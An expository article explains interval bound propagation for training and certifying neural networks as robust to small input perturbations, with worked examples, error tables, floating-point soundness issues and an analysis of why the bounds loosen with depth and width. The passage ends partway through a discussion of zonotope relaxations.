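# Interval bound propagation for training and certifying robust neural networks, from layered networks to equilibrium models

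## What does it mean to certify that a network is robust?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network's prediction stays the same under every small change to its input. It replaces each number in the network's computation with a lower and an upper bound, and uses interval arithmetic to carry these bounds from the input to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. That is fast enough to compute the bounds at every step of training, as well as on the finished network. Most work on IBP concerns image classifiers built from a sequence of layers, but some applies it to equilibrium networks, whose output is the solution of a fixed-point equation.

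### The property to prove

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions. The input is a vector x, for instance the pixel values of an image on a scale from 0 to 1. With z₀ = x, layer k computes

z_k = σ(W_k z_{k−1} + b_k),

where W_k is a matrix of weights, b_k is a vector of constants, and σ is an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. The last layer has no activation function. It outputs one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the logits fit the correct labels.

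A network can classify images accurately and still be fragile. Gowal and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.65% of the test images. When they let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1, the error rose to 27.72%, and at 0.2 it rose to 99.57%. Small changes chosen to cause a wrong prediction are called adversarial perturbations.

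Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so we cannot prove that a network recognises cats correctly. We can try to prove that a network is robust, because specifying robustness takes only a labelled image and a set of changes that should not affect the network's answer.

The usual set of allowed inputs is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the input x, which contains all inputs x′ with |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every coordinate j. This set is a box, or a square in two dimensions. In an image, all the pixels can change at once and independently, each by at most ε. The radii 2/255 and 8/255, common in work on colour images, correspond to 2 and 8 steps on the 255-step scale of ordinary digital colour.

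Write f_i(x) for the logit of class i and y for the correct class. The network is robust at x if

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the ball and every class i ≠ y.

The difference on the left is the margin over class i. Suppose a network gives an image of an eight the logit 4.0 for "eight" and 1.0 for "two", the only other class with a logit high enough to matter. The margin at the image is 3.0, but robustness depends on the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If that is 0.4, the network is robust throughout the ball. Certifying the network at this image means proving that the smallest margin is positive.

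Such a certificate covers only one image and one ball around it, not other images or changes that leave the ball. For example, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel barely alters how it looks but can change many pixel values by far more than ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) left open how to define a set of changes that matches what people see as similar.

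### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to the boundary, and repeats. Usually the attacker restarts the search from several random points and keeps the worst input found.

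If the search finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust over the ball, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. A failed search doesn't show whether the network is robust, because the loss over the ball can have many separate peaks and a method that only climbs can stop on a low one.

Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small convolutional network, an image of an eight and ε = 0.1. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found another image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

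Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail to find a misclassified input when the nearest one lay almost ε away from the original. This makes sense, since only a small part of the ball may then contain misclassified inputs. They also note that several published defences looked successful until someone designed attacks specifically for them. Some of those defences had left the misclassified inputs in place and only made the gradient useless for finding them.

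### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier decides the question for every input, given enough time. Tjeng and colleagues built one by translating the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need work. Take a ReLU with input t and output s, and suppose that t is known to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0 then s = t, and if u ≤ 0 then s = 0. In the remaining case the program gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

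s ≤ t − l(1 − a), s ≥ t, s ≤ u·a, s ≥ 0.

Setting a = 0 forces s = 0, and setting a = 1 forces s = t, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. A solver then searches the ball for a point where the logit of another class exceeds that of the correct class, and either finds such an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

Each undecided ReLU adds a 0-or-1 variable, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations to rule out. Deciding robustness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case, though typical cases can be much better. The way a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify, even when its size is fixed. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one produced by certified training had about 121 possibly undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds on average to verify. The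 one trained against PGD attacks had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes another complete method, branch and bound. The algorithm first computes a quick lower bound on the smallest margin. The network is robust if this bound is positive, and not robust if an attack finds a negative margin. Otherwise the algorithm splits the problem, for instance by cutting the ball in two, and repeats the process on each part. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, despite years of improvements to such methods, hard cases often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

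Incomplete verifiers, such as IBP, run faster than complete ones but give weaker results. They replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball with a larger set of simpler shape, called a relaxation, and find the smallest margin in it. Because the relaxation contains every output the network can produce, this margin is a sound lower bound on the true one, and a positive value proves that the network is robust on the ball. A negative value doesn't show whether the network is robust. In the example of the eight, the true smallest margin was 0.4, but an incomplete verifier might return a lower bound of −0.5, leaving the user without a proof even though the network is robust.

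*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, compares how much computation different methods need for a network with l layers of w units. Interval bounds take on the order of l·w² operations, several tighter relaxations take l·w³, and complete methods can take 2^(l·w).

Incomplete verifiers can greatly underestimate a network's robustness. Tjeng and colleagues measured the distance from MNIST test images to the nearest adversarial example and compared it with the distance these verifiers could guarantee. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance, even on small networks. At that ratio, the verifiers could certify a network that is robust at ε = 0.1 only up to about 0.05.

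Better engineering cannot close this gap for all networks. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any constant fraction of the true robust radius. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so a fast verifier could still come close to the true radius on particular networks. Certified training is an attempt to produce such networks.

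### Three losses and three accuracies

The same split between attack and proof runs through training. Ideally one would minimise the worst loss over the ball, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. What one can compute lies on either side of it:

loss at the attacked input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

The first inequality holds because the attacked input is one point in the ball. The second holds because the certified loss is computed from lower bounds on the margins instead of the margins themselves. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, goes up whenever a margin goes down, so underestimating the margins overestimates the loss. With two classes and margin m, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)). If PGD finds a margin of 1.0 in the example, the true minimum is 0.4 and the verifier's bound is −0.5, then the three losses are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.97,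 respectively.

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the left, which can fall while the true worst-case loss stays high. Certified training minimises the loss on the right, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss for each training example. How well this works depends on how far the bound is above the true worst-case loss and on how much lowering the bound compromises the network.

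Evaluation on test images has three measures to match. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack has done its worst. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network is correct on the whole ball. Here is how 1,000 test images might divide, with invented counts:

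| Outcome for the image | Images | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 100 | no | no | no |
| Correct, but PGD finds an adversarial example | 200 | yes | no | no |
| PGD finds nothing, and the verifier has no proof | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| PGD finds nothing, and the verifier has a proof | 600 | yes | yes | yes |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 90% | 70% | 60% |

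The network is correct and robust on somewhere between 60% and 70% of the images. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure, and a tighter verifier could raise the lower one, without any change to the network. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, so comparisons between papers have to account for both. Gowal and colleagues, for example, ran a complete verifier for up to ten minutes per image on most of their networks, tried a relaxation when time ran out, and counted any image still undecided as an error.

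Certified accuracy also requires the predicted label to be correct. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, but its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes would be only 10%.

The exact robust accuracy of some real networks is known. Tjeng and colleagues tested four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained with a certified method for a different radius, and their complete verifier determined for every test image whether the network was robust. The table gives error rates rather than accuracies, so the error under attack is the lower bound and the certified error is the upper bound.

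| ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Earlier certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The last column comes from an incomplete verifier, whose bounds were minimised in training. At ε = 0.1, the PGD attack and the incomplete verifier both give estimates within about 1.5 points of the true error. At ε = 0.4, PGD underestimates the true error by nearly ten points, and the incomplete verifier overestimates it by more than thirteen. Clean error also rises, from under 2% to over 26%, so a certified error means little without the clean error.

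### Where interval arithmetic comes from

IBP uses interval arithmetic, which comes from interval analysis. Ramon Moore conceived of interval analysis in 1958 and published the first systematic book on it, *Interval Analysis*, in 1966. Computers round the numbers they store, and calculating with intervals gave a range guaranteed to contain the true answer. According to his colleagues' memorial, *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Moore openly acknowledged that the method could give bounds far too wide on systems of linear equations. In the 1970s Radhia and Patrick Cousot brought intervals into computer science. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2024) recalls that Radhia wanted to calculate facts about a program's variables that others had to invent by hand, and that she began with intervals because she had a background in numerical analysis. Their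 theory, abstract interpretation, runs a program on simple sets of values instead of single values, with a proof that the sets include every value that can occur. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) applies this theory to a neural network by treating the network as a program, its layers as the instructions, and boxes as one of the theory's families of sets. The Cousots had the most trouble with loops, because the intervals could keep growing forever. A feed-forward network has no loops, so its bounds need only one pass through the layers, but the difficulty returns with an equilibrium network.

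## How does interval bound propagation carry bounds through a network?

IBP starts from the box of allowed inputs, with bounds x_j − ε and x_j + ε on coordinate j, and passes a box from layer to layer. A verifier can also clip these bounds to the range of valid pixel values, and the set of inputs is still a box. With ε = 0.1, a black pixel then lies in [0, 0.1] instead of [−0.1, 0.1].

At each operation, IBP computes the smallest and largest values that each unit can take as the operation's inputs range over the incoming box. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses Moore's term for the result, the natural interval extension, which chains together the exact ranges of the elementary operations.

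A network small enough to work by hand shows each step. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes, a and b:

t₁ = x₁ − x₂, t₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

h₁ = ReLU(t₁), h₂ = ReLU(t₂)

a = h₁ + h₂, b = h₁ − h₂

In matrix form, the first layer has weights W₁ = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and constants b₁ = (0, −0.5). At the input (0.6, 0.4), the hidden units are 0.2 and 0.5, so the logits are a = 0.7 and b = −0.3, and the network predicts class a. With ε = 0.15, the task is to prove that the network predicts class a for every x₁ in [0.45, 0.75] and every x₂ in [0.25, 0.55].

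### Affine layers

An affine layer computes weighted sums, t_i = Σ_j W_ij z_j + b_i. Suppose each z_j lies between l_j and u_j, so the possible inputs form a box. The term W_ij z_j is smallest at z_j = l_j if W_ij is positive and at z_j = u_j if it is negative. The coordinates vary independently, so all the terms can reach their minima at the same corner of the box. Adding these minima and b_i therefore gives the true minimum of t_i over the box.

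To write this for the whole layer, split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The new bounds are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

In the example, t₁ = x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is at its lower bound and x₂ is at its upper bound, which gives 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. The maximum of t₁ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both weights of t₂ are positive, so its bounds are 0.45 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.75 + 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.8.

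The same rule has a shorter form. Describe the box by its centre μ = (u + l)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, so that l = μ − r and u = μ + r. Substituting these into the lower bound gives

l′ = (W⁺ + W⁻)μ − (W⁺ − W⁻)r + b = (Wμ + b) − |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The upper bound is the same with a plus sign before |W|r. Hence

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r.

The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The constants b move the box without widening it, and the new radius depends on the sizes of the weights but not their signs. In the example, the centre (0.6, 0.4) goes to (0.2, 0.5) and the radius (0.15, 0.15) goes to (0.3, 0.3), which gives the same two intervals as before.

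A convolution slides one small filter of weights across an image, so it is an affine layer whose matrix has many zeros and repeated entries. IBP applies the filter to the centres and the filter's absolute values to the radii.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit by a mean m and a standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. In training, m and s come from the current batch of images, so they change with the inputs. At test time they are stored constants, and the layer computes

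γ(z − m)/s + β.

This is an affine layer with a single weight, γ/s, for each unit. Applying the formula to the old centre gives the new centre, and the radius is multiplied by |γ|/s. For example, with γ = −2 and s = 4, the radius halves and the old lower bound produces the new upper bound.

### Activations and branches

An increasing function is smallest at the lower end of an interval and largest at the upper end, so IBP applies the function to both bounds. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are all increasing. In the example's hidden layer, ReLU turns [−0.1, 0.5] into [0, 0.5] and leaves [0.2, 0.8] unchanged.

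After this step, the centre of a box may no longer match the network's value at the original input. The box for h₁ is centred at 0.25, but h₁ is 0.2 at (0.6, 0.4). IBP therefore cannot take its centres from the ordinary forward pass.

For an activation that both falls and rises, computing the bounds requires checking any turning points inside the interval as well as the endpoints. The SiLU function, z/(1 + e^(−z)), falls to about −0.278 near z = −1.28 and rises after that. On the interval [−2, 0], its endpoint values are −0.238 and 0, so checking only the endpoints would miss the minimum. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, note that interval bounds are efficient to compute for any activation made of finitely many rising and falling pieces.

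Many image classifiers also have residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. IBP adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds:

[l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂].

The resulting bounds are sound but can be loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two branches as independent even though both depend on the same input. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), which describes a verification tool from the French research agency CEA, gives a simple example. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0.

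Some architectures multiply two computed values, for instance when one unit gates another. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, so [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8].

### Why the bounds are sound

The proof that IBP never misses a possible output is an induction over layers. Let x′ be any allowed input, let z_k(x′) be the output of layer k on it, and let l_k and u_k be the bounds that IBP computes there. The claim is that

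l_k ≤ z_k(x′) ≤ u_k in every coordinate, for every layer k.

The claim holds for k = 0 because the first box contains the whole ball of allowed inputs. Now suppose it holds for layer k − 1, so that z_{k−1}(x′) lies in the box that enters layer k. IBP gives each unit in layer k bounds that hold at every point of that box, including z_{k−1}(x′). Each unit's actual value therefore lies between its bounds, so the claim holds for layer k. By induction, it holds for the logits.

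This argument does not require the layers to form a chain. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as a graph of operations without loops, which includes residual networks. A bounding rule is sound if, whenever the inputs of an operation lie in their intervals, its output lies in the interval that the rule gives. If every rule is sound, so are the bounds for the whole graph, by induction over the order in which the network evaluates its operations. *TorchLean* implements a core of IBP on this basis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. In one demonstration, a linear classifier recognised 349 of 360 test images of digits, and a Lean program certified 318 of them at ε = 0.02.

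A bound can be sound but too loose to be useful. For example, the interval from −∞ to +∞ is a sound bound on any logit. George and colleagues ran their IBP on 30 verification problems for fully connected MNIST networks and proved none of them. A method that propagates linear bounds instead of boxes proved six.

### What a pass costs

Matrix products and convolutions account for nearly all the computation in a typical network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications in an ordinary pass. In centre and radius form, IBP needs a million multiplications for Wμ and another million for |W|r. Splitting W by sign and computing the two bounds directly takes four matrix products instead of two, which is why Gowal and colleagues use centres and radii for affine layers.

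Activations are easier to handle with lower and upper bounds, so the algorithm converts between these and the midpoint and radius at every layer. Each conversion takes only a few additions and halvings per unit, a few thousand operations in this example. The whole computation therefore takes close to the work of two forward passes. Unlike in complete verification, the amount of work does not depend on how many ReLUs the bounds leave undecided.

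Training adds an ordinary forward pass for the clean loss and a backward pass for gradients. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one run through the training images) for standard training and 3.5 seconds for training with IBP. Adversarial training took 8.5 seconds because it ran seven steps of PGD for each batch. An earlier certified method, based on a tighter relaxation, took two minutes.

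Training with IBP can be slow overall, even though each step is fast. Shi, Wang and colleagues note in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that IBP takes about as much computation per batch as standard training, but that the best results at the time usually came from schedules with hundreds or thousands of epochs of warm-up.

### Comparing the classes before bounding them

In the last step of the small network, the hidden boxes [0, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.8] give the logit a = h₁ + h₂ the bounds [0.2, 1.3] and the logit b = h₁ − h₂ the bounds [−0.8, 0.3]. Class a wins everywhere if b − a is always negative. Subtracting the lowest a from the highest b gives b − a an upper bound of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Since this is positive, the bounds don't prove that class a wins everywhere.

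This bound combines two situations that cannot occur together. Logit b reaches 0.3 only if h₁ = 0.5, and logit a falls to 0.2 only if h₁ = 0. Subtracting the formulas before computing any bounds avoids the conflict:

b − a = (h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ + h₂) = −2h₂.

Since h₂ lies in [0.2, 0.8], the difference lies in [−1.6, −0.4]. Class a therefore wins by at least 0.4 on every allowed input, so the network is certified at this point.

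| Quantity | Value at (0.6, 0.4) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| t₁ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| t₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| h₁ = ReLU(t₁) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h₂ = ReLU(t₂) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| a = h₁ + h₂ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| b = h₁ − h₂ | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| b − a, from separate logit boxes | −1.0 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
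| b − a = −2h₂ | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The bound of −0.4 happens to be exact. At the allowed input (0.45, 0.25), both hidden units equal 0.2, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.

Gowal and colleagues call this step elision of the last layer. Let w_i be the row of final weights for class i, β_i its constant, y the correct class and h the last hidden vector. Then

f_i − f_y = (w_i − w_y)·h + (β_i − β_y).

The right-hand side is again an affine function of h. For each wrong class i, IBP computes the row difference w_i − w_y and applies the affine rule once.

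Elision never loosens the bound. Let r_j be the radius of hidden unit j. With separate logit boxes, the unit adds (|w_ij| + |w_yj|)r_j to the radius of the logit difference. With elision, it adds |w_ij − w_yj|r_j. The two amounts are equal when the weights have opposite signs. When the signs match, elision reduces the radius by twice the smaller absolute weight times r_j. In the example, only h₁ has weights with matching signs. Both weights are 1 and its radius is 0.25, so elision lowers the bound by 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5, from +0.1 to −0.4.

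For a classifier with no hidden layer, elision gives the exact smallest margin in the ℓ∞ ball. For the margin over class i, this is the value at x minus ε times the sum of |w_yj − w_ij| over j.

The improvement comes from combining the matrices before computing bounds, so adding a layer that subtracts the logits is not enough. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states the verification problem with such a layer, which outputs the margin over each class. If IBP first computed a box for the logits and then passed it through the extra layer, the example would again give +0.1. The two layers can be combined because no activation separates them. Hidden layers have a ReLU in between, so they cannot be combined this way.

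Papers differ on whether "the IBP bound" includes elision. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) bounds each logit separately and defines the IBP bound as the lower bound of the correct logit minus the upper bound of each other logit. Gowal and colleagues use elision, which gave them a small but consistent gain in training. The two definitions can give different certified accuracies for the same network.

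### Rounding

The soundness proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of almost every operation. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this rounding affects both the verifier's calculation and the network's.

Rounding in the verifier can push a lower bound above the true minimum. If the margin's exact lower bound is slightly negative, the computed one may be positive and produce a false certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can use outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up after each operation, to the nearest number the computer can store. Each computed interval then contains the exact one, so the induction still works. In centre and radius form, the verifier must also enlarge the radius to cover any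 rounding of the centre.

Outward rounding slows the analysis, so verifiers do not always use it. Lemesle and colleagues offer it in PyRAT only on ordinary processors, not on graphics processors (GPUs), and users can turn it off for speed. Xie and Alanwar compute their bounds in 64-bit arithmetic, then use outward rounding to recheck most of the certificates they report.

These checks still concern the ideal network with real-number arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its sums, so the result can depend on the order of addition. Single-precision arithmetic cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ therefore gives 2, but 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because rounding removes each 1. A verifier that uses the first order gets the interval [2, 2], even with outward rounding, and this interval does not contain the output of a network that uses the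 second order.

Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed with outward rounding contain the exact value for any order of addition. The bounds also contain the floating-point output if the network always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order. They show that the bounds can miss the floating-point output if the order is unknown or varies between runs, as it can on a GPU.

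Hwang and colleagues describe another method that is sound when the order of operations is fixed. It computes the bounds with the network's own operations and its usual rounding to the nearest number. This works because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded endpoints still enclose every rounded value between them. The method needs lower and upper bounds throughout, because the centre and radius form performs operations that the network does not. Its guarantee covers only the floating-point network, not the ideal network in exact arithmetic.

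False certificates occur in practice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched the ball around it for an image that the network misclassified when run. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that react to rounding. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten verifier configurations against such switches, and all ten missed the altered behaviour on at least some images.

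The risk of false certificates appears to be small for a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray studied certificates for changes measured by Euclidean distance, based on a network's maximum sensitivity to its input rather than on IBP. On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, false certificates appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at commonly used radii found none among the certified test images.

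Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently.

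## Why are the boxes larger than the set of true outputs?

IBP computes exact bounds for a single layer given its incoming box, but composing layers makes the bounds loose. The true outputs of a layer rarely fill a box, so the smallest box around them also contains vectors that the layer never produces. The next layer's bounds have to cover those vectors too.

The smallest box around the true output differences f_i − f_y would decide robustness exactly, because robustness depends only on the largest value of each difference, and these values are the box's upper bounds. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They also draw a small network with two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and two classes. The largest difference it can produce is −0.3, so it is robust, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6.

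### Lost dependence

The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) equals 1 for every x in [0, 1], because both ReLU inputs are nonnegative and (x + 1) − x = 1. IBP bounds the first ReLU by [1, 2] and the second by [0, 1], and subtracting these intervals gives [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2].

Each of the two intervals is exact, but together they omit that both units depend on the same x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the pair of hidden values moves along a line segment from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The smallest box around that segment is a square. The bounds 0 and 2 come from its corners (1, 1) and (2, 0), which would require x to be 0 in one unit and 1 in the other.

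Whether this matters depends on what the next layer does with the two units. If it added them, the true range would be [1, 3] and IBP would also give [1, 3], because both units are smallest at x = 0 and largest at x = 1. IBP's range is too wide when the effects of an input change partly cancel, because IBP adds the sizes of the effects and ignores the cancellation.

### The wrapping effect

Lost dependence can compound from layer to layer even if the network has no activations at all. Consider a layer that rotates the plane by 45°:

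t₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, t₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

A layer that rotates its input by 45° turns the square in which both coordinates lie in [−1, 1] into a diamond with corners at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest axis-aligned box around this diamond has radius √2. IBP passes that box to the next layer, which rotates it, so the new bounding box is again √2 times as wide. Eight such layers make a full turn and return every point to where it started. The true output set is therefore the original square, but the IBP box has radius (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the area.

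The first output of the second rotation is (t₁ − t₂)/√2 = −x₂, because the x₁ terms cancel. IBP misses this cancellation because it uses only the intervals for t₁ and t₂, not their formulas in terms of x₁ and x₂. Each interval has radius √2, so IBP computes a radius of 2 for an output whose true radius is 1.

The study of this growth, called the wrapping effect, goes back to Moore's work on interval analysis. For a rotation by an angle θ, Xie and Alanwar give the growth per step as |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This factor is largest at 45°, where it is √2, and is 1 at 90°, where the rotated square lines up with the axes again. In a network that applies the same layer at every time step, the box can keep growing until the input sequence ends.

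### Growth with width and depth

Real layers have hundreds of units instead of two, and the loss per layer is correspondingly larger. Before training, the weights are random. Suppose that they are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that a layer has n inputs, each with radius r. IBP gives output i the radius

r′_i = r · Σ_j |W_ij|.

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the layer multiplies the radius by nσ√(2/π) on average. A common choice is σ = 1/√n, which keeps ordinary signals at about the same size from one linear layer to the next. The factor is then √(2n/π), which is about 18 for a layer with 500 inputs. Shi and colleagues identify these exploding bounds as one reason IBP training is unstable at the start, and propose a different initialisation.

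A wide box is not necessarily a loose one, since the true set of outputs may have grown as well. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues compare IBP with the smallest possible box. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and input radii ε, the two boxes have the same centre and these radii:

smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

The radius of the smallest box comes from multiplying the layers' weight matrices and then taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying, so nothing can cancel. The propagation tightness τ of an output is the radius of the smallest box divided by the radius of the IBP box. It is 1 if IBP is exact and close to 0 if the IBP box is far too wide. Two successive rotations by 45° have a tightness of 1/2, and eight have a tightness of 1/16.

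For two random linear layers with n hidden units between them, τ follows from a short calculation. The effect of input j on output i is a sum over all hidden units k:

Σ_k W₂,ik W₁,kj.

IBP adds the absolute values of the n terms. Each has an average size of (2/π)σ₁σ₂, so the total is (2/π)σ₁σ₂n. The true effect is the absolute value of the sum. For fixed first-layer weights, the sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ₂ times the length of the vector of weights leaving input j, which is close to σ₁√n. The average absolute value is therefore about √(2/π)σ₁σ₂√n. Dividing the second result by the first gives

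τ ≈ √(π/(2n)).

With 500 hidden units, τ is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the smallest box. This ratio equals the growth factor found above because, with σ = 1/√n, the smallest box keeps its average width through the second layer, so nearly all the growth of the IBP box in that layer is looseness.

The standard deviations of the initial weights cancel out of the tightness ratio. Smaller initial weights can stop the boxes from growing, but they shrink the smallest possible box by the same factor. As Mao and colleagues note, the tightness therefore stays the same.

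Depth has a stronger effect than width. For L random linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of average radii is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, with n set to the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For six layers with 500 units in each hidden layer, the ratio is at most 0.056³, so the average radius of the IBP box is more than 5,000 times what it needs to be.

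Random ReLU networks have slightly tighter bounds than random linear ones. At any input, about half of the hidden units are inactive and do not pass on small changes, so the network behaves like a linear one of half the width. This multiplies the two-layer tightness by √2 in the limit of large width. In simulations on MNIST, the ratio was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414.

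Finding the smallest box around a ReLU network's true outputs is as hard as complete verification, so Mao and colleagues define a local tightness instead. In a small enough ball around an input, no ReLU changes state, and the network is linear. Setting the rows of the inactive units to zero in each matrix gives a linear network to which the same ratio applies. Larger balls contain undecided ReLUs, so the local value is an approximation there. On a small MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.05, the local tightness differed from the exact ratio by no more than about 0.5% on average up to that radius, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1. Training with IBP raises the tightness far above its initial value.

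### What zonotopes and linear bounds keep

Other relaxations avoid much of this loss by recording how units depend on one another. A zonotope is the set of all vectors

c + Ge, where every coordinate of e lies in [−1, 1].

The vector c is the centre, and each coordinate of e is a variable that all the units share. In the first example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e. The two ReLUs then equal 1.5 + 0.5e and 0.5 + 0.5e, and their difference is exactly 1 because the e terms cancel. An affine layer turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, with no loss of precision. After eight rotations, G is back to its original value, so the zonotope is the original square.

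Zonotopes become imprecise at undecided ReLUs. If the input t of a ReLU lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, let λ = u/(u − l). Then

λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ λ(t − l).

A common method replaces the ReLU with the line halfway between these two lines and adds a new variable to cover the distance from it to either one. The output still depends on the old variables through λt, but the new variable cannot cancel with any earlier one.

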